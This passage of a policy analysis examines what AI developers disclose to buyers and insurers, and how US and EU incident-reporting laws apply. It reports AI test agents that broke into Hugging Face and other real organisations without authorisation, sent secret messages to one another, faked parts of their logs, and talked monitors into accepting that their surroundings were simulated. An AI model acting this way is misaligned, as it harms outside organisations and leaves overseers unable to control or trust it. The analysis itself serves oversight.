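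Whether OpenAI knew depends on what counts as knowing. A warning may be in a log that nobody has read. Someone may read it without seeing why it matters, or may understand it but not tell the people who can stop the test. Outsiders don't learn of the warning in any of these cases, but only someone who understands it can decide to withhold it.

A team noticed the behaviour in late May, but the leaders who would handle the July incident did not learn of its significance. The responders on 27 June had found the cause of the alert, but the on-call staff still judged that the run could continue, so this was a mistake of judgement more than a lack of information. By 5 July OpenAI knew it had a serious security problem. It took the affected system offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and tightened its controls, then restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

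OpenAI therefore knew before the intrusion that its test agents were misbehaving. Nothing published so far suggests that it knew before 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that they had attacked Hugging Face. On 17 July it asked for news about its own data, which would have been strange if it had known its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's records nevertheless contained evidence of the attack while it was happening. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and OpenAI had software that could read such reasoning and flag trouble, but it was not running it on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors' detection of such behaviour after it knew what to look for. OpenAI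 also later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model.

OpenAI admits that it was slow to escalate early warnings. It wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report published the same day uses "could have". OpenAI explains that such behaviour does not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it can take several specialist teams. This is plausible, because one team may see a message board used by AI agents as a curiosity and another may see it as a network fault.

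Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. A company facing legal claims would rather say that it had not understood a warning than that it had understood and ignored it. But OpenAI volunteered the decision of 27 June, which makes it look bad. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Their review therefore can't confirm what staff knew in May and June. Investigators may find out more, since Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

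### Anthropic found its own incidents late

Anthropic's disclosures suggest that the problem is not limited to OpenAI. Two days after OpenAI's public statement, Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day the company had found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic told the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed the unauthorised access.

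For about three months, the evidence of the earliest break-ins sat in files that nobody had properly examined. A one-day search found it, but Anthropic had no particular reason to search until a competitor had an accident. If an insurer had asked in June whether Anthropic's models had ever broken into a real company, Anthropic would probably have honestly said no.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed the incident because it did not cover all the tests with internet access. Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious.

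That is some reassurance that such incidents are rare, but less than it appears from the numbers. Anthropic also tested newer monitors on the old incidents, and those that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness missed the case involving Claude Mythos 5 because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic also changed its mind about the incidents it had found. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had been told that they were in a simulation and appeared to believe it. By September it thought the models had leaned towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and had been reckless. It regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Its tests before release had not revealed that the models could misbehave this severely.

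This change matters for pricing. If the only fault was a test environment wrongly connected to the internet, an insurer could ask for better isolation and treat the risk as largely resolved. But if the models tend to explain away signs that they are doing harm, they might do so elsewhere. Anthropic considers that unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and other safeguards are running. Still, an underwriter who read the complete records and Anthropic's explanation in July might well have priced the wrong risk.

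A less harmful case came out in October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, suggesting that it might have information about one of them. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, adds that Anthropic disclosed a separate incident in which a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had received the tip in July but could hardly have guessed that it came from an AI company's test.

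### What outsiders could have done with the May and June signals

A firm like the furniture retailer, with a customer-service agent built on an OpenAI model, would have gained little from knowing about the message board. The agents in the tests ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The news would have mattered more to a business that lets an agent run for hours with access to passwords and the internet. Such a business could have restricted the agent's access, or asked OpenAI whether the safeguards on its product would have caught the behaviour.

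OpenAI's logs show that in late May agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, and it is not clear that its staff noticed at the time. But a warning in May would have given Hugging Face over six weeks before the intrusion to look for exposed tokens and cancel them. The warning would have been useful whether or not Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer, so a rule that developers must warn their buyers could miss the firms that a test puts at risk.

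OpenAI's insurer would have had to decide how much the signals should change its estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that it put the yearly chance of such a break-in at 1 in 200 and the cost at $10 million, for an expected loss of $50,000. It then hears that agents have reached the internet without permission. If developers heading for a break-in are ten times as likely to report this as other developers, the odds of a break-in rise from 1:199 to 10:199. That raises the probability to about 4.8% and the expected loss to about $480,000.

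But perhaps nearly every developer sees its agents behave this way. If developers that later have a break-in are only one and a half times as likely as others to report this behavior, the expected loss rises to just $75,000. To tell which figure is closer, an insurer needs to know how often these signals precede a loss and how often they don't. One developer's records can't show that, but a log of near misses across all the developers, as METR proposes, would help.

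Only two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the intrusion, so an insurer that reviewed OpenAI's records once a year would almost certainly have been too late. It might have done better to agree in advance on what happens after an alert. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that, for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, if the alert had counted as severe enough, staff would have had to show that it was false before the run could continue past 30 minutes.

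An insurer would also have had to ask the right question. An underwriter with a short summary of the June alert would probably not have judged it better than the staff who investigated it. But staff had seen three worrying things by 5 July, and the leaders handling the last of them did not know about the message board. An insurer could have asked that week whether any model under test had reached the internet without permission in the past 90 days. To answer correctly, somebody at OpenAI would have had to ask the other teams what they had seen.

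## How much do developers disclose by choice?

AI developers voluntarily publish most of what buyers and insurers can read about their models, although laws now require some disclosures. This information appears mainly in system cards, safety frameworks and posts about incidents. Some developers also let government testers examine a model before release.

### What outsiders can infer from the documents

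A system card lists the tests a developer ran and chose to publish, usually with scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) quotes similar figures from IBM, which gave one of its Granite models 0.81 for not leaking personal information, on a scale where higher is better. A buyer could compare this with a later model's score on the same test, but an insurer can't turn it into the probability of a claim, because that also depends on what personal data the deployer gives the model and who tries to extract it.

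Outsiders also can't see the tests a developer left out. None of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so a good score may partly reflect memorized answers. Even a complete and honest card can be wrong about the risk, as when Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to reveal how recklessly Claude could behave.

Safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, describe the dangers a developer watches for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Seven of the 13 companies published the level at which they would consider a risk unacceptable. Publishing that level gives outsiders a standard for judging the company later, but they can rarely check whether the company keeps its promises, and the company can rewrite them.

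An incident post is good evidence that something went wrong, but the developer chooses when to publish it and how much to include. OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face break-in left out the signs its staff had seen in May and June. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, argues that voluntary investigations this year left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. A developer that publishes no incident posts may have had no incidents, or may not have looked for any.

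### Government tests

Governments can sometimes publish what a developer has not. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported the unauthorised actions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and also disclosed unauthorised actions by agents running on an OpenAI model. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Reuters' *New report raises concerns over safeguards for advanced AI agents* (2026).

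But developers can withdraw access they give voluntarily. Seven weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Anthropic had now declined to submit a model twice in a month. An insurer loses an independent source of information when a company refuses, but it shouldn't conclude that the new models are worse, since the company may have other reasons.

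Outsiders see less in the United States. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

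*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House also finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing models' hacking abilities. The White House did not publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and later declined to release key documents about it to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A buyer who hears that a model went through these tests therefore does not know the result or what would have counted as a failure.

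### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index to measure how much AI companies publish. The 2025 edition scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources that went into a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects.

Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers separately scored every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points.

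IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Of the other large American developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. IBM's score suggests that developers' secrecy is at least partly a choice.

The most important gaps for pricing risk concern what happens after a model is released. The companies earned an average of 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. Six of the 13, including Google and Meta, earned nothing for usage data. An insurer that hears of ten failures cannot tell whether they happened in a thousand uses or a billion unless it knows how much customers use the model.

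Companies also disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about their risks. Twelve companies published tests of capabilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence on how well their safeguards work.

A high score doesn't always mean outsiders have the information. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a fact and naming whoever has it. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got full marks for usage data, yet no company gave detailed figures on how much customers used its model. Writer and IBM both said their customers hadn't given them key information about usage. This is useful to an insurer, which then knows to ask the deployers.

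### Why the average score fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, or 40 in the paper's abstract. It is tempting to conclude that developers became much more secretive, but most of the fall comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. The published scores allow a rough breakdown:

| Companies | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scored in both years | about 55 | 49 |
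| Five scored only in 2024 | about 63 | – |
| Four scored only in 2025 | – | 21.5 |
| All | 58 | 41 |

Among the nine companies scored in both years, the average score fell by about six points, roughly a third of the total fall. The rest came from replacing five fairly open companies with xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Even the six points reflect changes to the indicators as well as secrecy. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were modified and nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Wan and colleagues don't report scoring the old disclosures on the new indicators, so the number of points due to these changes is unknown.

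Mistral's drop from 55 to 18 accounts for about four of those points. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, but the researchers compiled the one for 2025, and the reports they compiled scored about half as much as those from companies. Mistral had also replaced a flagship model that anybody could download with a closed one.

Some companies did withdraw information. OpenAI named the provider of its computing power in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Developers probably became somewhat less open, but by much less than 17 points.

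The December 2025 edition is still the latest on the project's website. It covers the companies' flagship models as of May 2025, so it is a poor guide to what they have published about their 2026 models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer, but it grades companies' safety practices, so its results can't be compared with these scores.

### Agents come with less evidence than models

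A retailer that deploys a customer-service agent needs to know how the whole agent behaves, including its tools and permissions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agent products. It found no internal safety results for 25 and no information about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards.

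The researchers relied on public documents and did not test the agents themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The companies may never have run some of the missing tests. They probably ran others without publishing the results, which a business customer may be able to see under a confidentiality agreement.

HubSpot's disclosure about its Breeze agents, which businesses can adapt to their own work, is typical. HubSpot said that an outside firm had tested the system's security by trying to break into it, but did not disclose the method or the results. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer complains that many developers focus on the safety of the underlying model and disclose little about the agents built on it. An agent may still make harmful mistakes,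 such as approving the wrong refund, even if its underlying model refuses to write malware.

### Why developers hold back

Legal exposure is one reason for developers to withhold information. Wan and colleagues point out that reporting a risk could help customers sue if that risk later harms them. Copyright cases give developers a similar reason not to describe their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. A company that publishes only what its lawyers consider safe may leave out the facts that would change an insurer's estimate of the risk.

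Competition is another reason developers withhold information. Anthropic told the researchers that 27 of the 100 items were proprietary. Google declined to disclose the amount of computing power behind its model because competitors could combine that figure with other details to work out its methods. The concern is plausible for training methods, but a competitor would learn much less from how often a finished product gives customers a wrong answer.

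Developers also cite security as a reason not to disclose. Google argued that details of its training data could help people who want to corrupt it. The risk varies a good deal from one item to another. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for that item, and Wan and colleagues think disclosure at that level reduces security little, if at all.

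Finally, a developer chooses what to test. Good capability results help sell a model, while a test of how often the model invents store policies might only produce bad news. A firm that never runs that test has no results to withhold, so an insurer can infer little from its silence.

Developers may also see little to gain from being unusually open. The Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no strong reason to aim for a high one.

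### Could developers disclose in confidence?

Some details are dangerous to publish. A working jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) would help attackers until the developer fixed the problem. But it would be enough for an underwriter to know how often jailbreaks succeed and how long the developer takes to fix them.

Other details could mislead if disclosed without context. Suppose an OpenAI model attacked infrastructure in 20% of test runs (an invented figure) without the usual ChatGPT safeguards. Given the hundredfold reduction OpenAI reported, the rate with safeguards could be below 0.2%. An insurer that saw only the first number might charge far too much. The developer could avoid this by providing both numbers and explaining how the tests differed.

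Both arguments are stronger against publication than against disclosure in confidence. Developers already share sensitive material in confidence, as four of them did with METR. This is still risky for developers, because an insurer might leak the material or also cover a competitor, and a claimant might obtain the documents in a lawsuit. If a developer won't show an underwriter even summary figures in confidence, it is more likely to be worried about lawsuits or competitors than about danger to the public.

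### What developers tell one another

The Frontier Model Forum runs a confidential channel of this kind for its members, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to access models without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The agreement restricts the sharing to member firms, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

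A few months later, Future of Life Institute (2025) still found it unclear how the members were using the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, safety protocols and information about security flaws, but gave no figures. The Forum planned to try sharing information with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies. It also mentioned possible channels to governments and "relevant stakeholders", but did not name buyers or insurers.

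There is no public sign that buyers or insurers see any of this material. They may benefit indirectly if a developer fixes a flaw that a competitor has found, but they can't adjust a price or contract for a flaw they haven't heard of. Much of the material would also be of limited use to them, because the agreement covers threats to national security and public safety. It probably wouldn't cover a chatbot giving customers a false returns policy.

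The Forum also wants to keep sharing separate from reporting to regulators. Its slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), advise against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a duty to report. This makes some sense, because companies would share less if every warning to a competitor could start an official case. But regulators then can't count on hearing what developers tell one another.

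### Do business customers get more?

The four companies in the Transparency Index that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business buyers ask for more disclosure because they take on some of a model's risk when they build the model into a product. IBM, for instance, contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data in its advertising.

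All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores. This doesn't explain the gap, because Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote their own and averaged only 36. Still, four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored 39, below Google and Anthropic. IBM and Writer may also risk less by being open, since the companies thought to use the most computing power are the most secretive about it. One company declined to take part because it considered such transparency inappropriate for a business-focused firm.

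The gap is widest for training data and other resources, where the business-focused companies earned about five times as many points as the rest. This fits the idea that buyers' demand affects disclosure, because a business that fears a copyright claim has good reason to ask where the data came from.

Buyers seem to have had less success with safety results. In the Agent Index, products for businesses lacked 66% of the safety information the researchers looked for, against 44% for chat products. Developers of the business products mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance, and many publish the security certificates that corporate buyers are used to requesting. If enough buyers insisted on seeing failure rates before purchase, developers might publish those too, but neither index has direct evidence of this.

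## What must developers report, and to whom?

Since 1 January 2026, developers of the largest AI models have had to report their most serious accidents to the State of California. Similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Developers send these reports to public authorities in confidence, so buyers and insurers will learn little from them. The laws also cover very few accidents. According to a California official, OpenAI did not even have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

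### The American and European duties compared

The three state laws use almost the same words. They apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the California law in an online archive, defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or bodily injury.
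- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

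| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What buyers and insurers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since 1 January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | No reports; an anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No reports; an anonymised yearly summary from 1 January 2028 |
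| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | No reports; an anonymised yearly summary by 1 January 2029 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No right to see reports |
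| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027 for stand-alone systems) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No right to see reports |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

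The EU's reporting threshold is lower than California's in some ways. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. But the reporting duty in Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems. The July 2026 omnibus, which amended the Act, postponed the main rules for those systems, so providers are unlikely to file many reports under Article 73 before December 2027.

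Law firms' summaries can give the wrong impression of when reporting starts in Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports in a sentence that begins with the date 1 January 2028, but in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, that date applies to safety frameworks and independent audits. The section on incident reports has no start date of its own, so it takes effect with the act on 1 January 2027. Another summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), gives New York's threshold as 100 people, but the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets it at 50, the same as California's.

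The reporting deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start once a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion. This could matter for a company like OpenAI, where different teams had each seen part of the evidence. A court would still have to decide whether a company has learned a fact when only one team knows it.

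Enforcement is weaker for smaller developers. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A frontier developer with less revenue has the same duty to report, but faces no civil penalty under the act if it fails to do so.

None of these duties would normally require a report when a furniture retailer's AI customer-service agent invents a 90-day returns policy. Suppose a faulty model update caused the same error at 2,000 retailers and cost each $1 million. The $2 billion total would exceed California's figure, but inventing a returns policy is not on the list of catastrophic conduct, so the developer probably wouldn't have to report it. Many insurers fear this kind of correlated loss.

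### What happens to a report in California

California exempts incident reports from its Public Records Act, the law that lets people request state documents. The legislature said that publishing the reports could endanger people or make it harder to deal with an incident. Officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reporting law has no similar provision for sharing reports with buyers, insurers or companies that a model has attacked.

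Even an underwriter who obtained a report might learn little from it, because the state's form has to cover only the date of the incident, why it qualifies for reporting, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. Developers file both these summaries and their incident reports confidentially through one portal, according to the Office of Emergency Services' web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are more likely than the incident reports to give early warning, because a developer can write one without having had an accident.

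From 1 January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Insurers can presumably read the report too, and it should at least give them some idea of whether reportable incidents are happening. But few companies train models this large, so the office may have to leave out most of the useful details to keep the companies anonymous. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

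Buyers can read the report that a developer must publish when it releases a new frontier model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must generally describe what kind of information it removed and why.

New York's law allows for more useful disclosure because the yearly report it requires must also include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, the state's insurance regulator, which will therefore hold developers' incident reports. However, the law provides for sharing those reports only with other government bodies.

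### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

On 10 August 2026 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The statutory definition largely supports this, but less clearly than his remark suggests.

The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and were looking for the answers to a test. Even if they had stolen a frontier model's weights, the incident would have been reportable as theft of weights only if somebody had been hurt. OpenAI arguably lost control of its agents, but loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

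The part about catastrophic risk describes the agents' conduct well, since it lists both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from a developer's control. But the known harm was far below the thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

That leaves deception, the only part of the definition that does not require anyone to have suffered harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a legal analysis, divide it into three conditions and find room for doubt about each:

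- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information, which may qualify. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide what they did.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This is arguably met, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company.
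- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills do increase the harm a model could cause, but so do most improvements in AI, and a break-in with limited financial losses and no injuries is a long way from a mass disaster.

The exclusion for evaluations in the second condition applies only to the deception part of the definition, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. Some press reports simplified this. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* stated that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

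Arnold and Llerena's July analysis and Snow's comments both predate the findings that METR and Redwood Research published in late August. Mission Local reports that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it does not settle whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, so Snow's conclusion is still defensible.

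A mandatory report would probably have added little in this case. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and made a public statement the next day, while California's deadline for a report would have been 4 August. Hugging Face would have gained more from hearing about the warning signs in May and June, but none of the three states has a general requirement that developers report near misses.

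OpenAI's public statement was voluntary, so outsiders can't count on one every time. Mission Local also mentions a May incident in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. The public learned of OpenAI's connection to it from Reuters, and California's law did not require a report on that incident either. Insurers can't assume that developers are following the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

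### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had supported only after the governor signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information.

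This would be a much lower threshold, since it requires neither an injury nor a billion-dollar loss, and it would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The extension to unreleased models would change incident reports less, because developers already have to state whether an incident involved internal use. But OpenAI's request was mainly about monitoring and security, so lawmakers would still have to decide whom developers should tell about the incidents they find.

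The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, welcomed the specific proposal but found it "a little funny" that OpenAI now described itself as a supporter of SB 53.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

Most governments have no leading AI developer within their borders, so they have to regulate models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in twenty such places, counting the EU as one. Eleven have at least one provision in each of the study's four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only five have more than one provision in every area.

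Many of the provisions are weak, and only 22% of them across the four areas are in binding law. The paper is a working draft with data up to 30 July 2026, so the exact figures may change.

The reporting duties mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes. They fall more often on companies that use AI, such as platforms and supervised firms, than on developers. A bank might report an AI failure to its financial supervisor while a hospital reports one to a health authority. If both failures came from the same model, neither authority would necessarily learn of the link, though an insurer covering both organizations would want to know about it.

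Schwab and colleagues also describe a comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for grouping related incidents that are each too small to report. Without such a mechanism, it is harder to spot a fault that costs many businesses a little money each.

### Why the counts can't be compared

Even if every authority published its reports, adding them up would be misleading, because some rules cover only actual harm and others also cover events that could have caused harm. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten test runs. A register of injuries would presumably list none of them, while a register that included potential harm might list all 19, or fewer if it grouped actions from the same run. An insurer comparing the two totals might mistake this difference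 in definitions for a difference in how dangerous each country's AI is.

The EU and California both count actual harm, but under different conditions. If a high-risk medical system gave advice that killed one patient, the death could be a serious incident under EU law. In California, a single death counts only if it is part of a catastrophe or results from a loss of control or from someone tampering with or stealing the model's weights.

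Reporting frameworks also vary in the technical information they require about the AI systems involved (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The paper adds that the number of users harmed may be difficult to assess when a report is due, so that figure might be better left to a follow-up. An insurer may therefore learn from an early report that something went wrong but not how much it will cost. Public incident databases don't solve the problem either, because two of them, AIID and AIAAIC, each use their own definitions (*A five-layer framework for AI governance*, 2025).

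### What the law requires developers to tell investors

Investors have a stronger legal claim to information than buyers or insurers do. Under American securities law, a company that sells shares to the public must disclose the material facts in its prospectus, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors can sue if the prospectus is misleading. Anthropic had to meet this disclosure standard in its 2026 prospectus. Prospectuses are public, so business customers and insurers can read them too.

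Whether a loss is material depends on the size of the company. A break-in that costs an outside firm $5 million may be immaterial to investors in a developer with billions in revenue, though it would matter a great deal to the outside firm's insurer. A scandal about a model might reduce the developer's market value by billions without hurting anyone. Investors would need to know about it, but California's SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in share value from the damage it counts. Neither securities disclosure nor SB 53 is designed to reveal the medium-sized customer losses that a business insurer has to price.

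### The case for narrow thresholds

One reason to limit reporting is its cost, especially for small companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, who objected that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's SB 53, which California's lawmakers had also narrowed to meet opponents' concerns. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits.

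Stricter rules might also protect large companies from competition. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI-control company, thinks OpenAI's proposal could burden new competitors with extra staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI said that better security for its tests had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

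These are mostly the costs of preventing and detecting incidents. Filling in a short form about an incident the developer has already found costs much less. The duty to report applies only to companies that train extremely large models, so it would not affect most start-ups. Cost is therefore a better argument against OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty than against a lower threshold for reports.

Developers also worry about trade secrets, though the state laws already address much of this concern by keeping reports confidential. Arnold and Llerena agree that developers need clear confidentiality rules, and suggest that companies could submit anonymised and combined reports. But they warn that information is of little use if it stays in a state agency with limited authority. They want governments to be able to share it with capable federal agencies and, where appropriate, warn the public and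 vulnerable companies.

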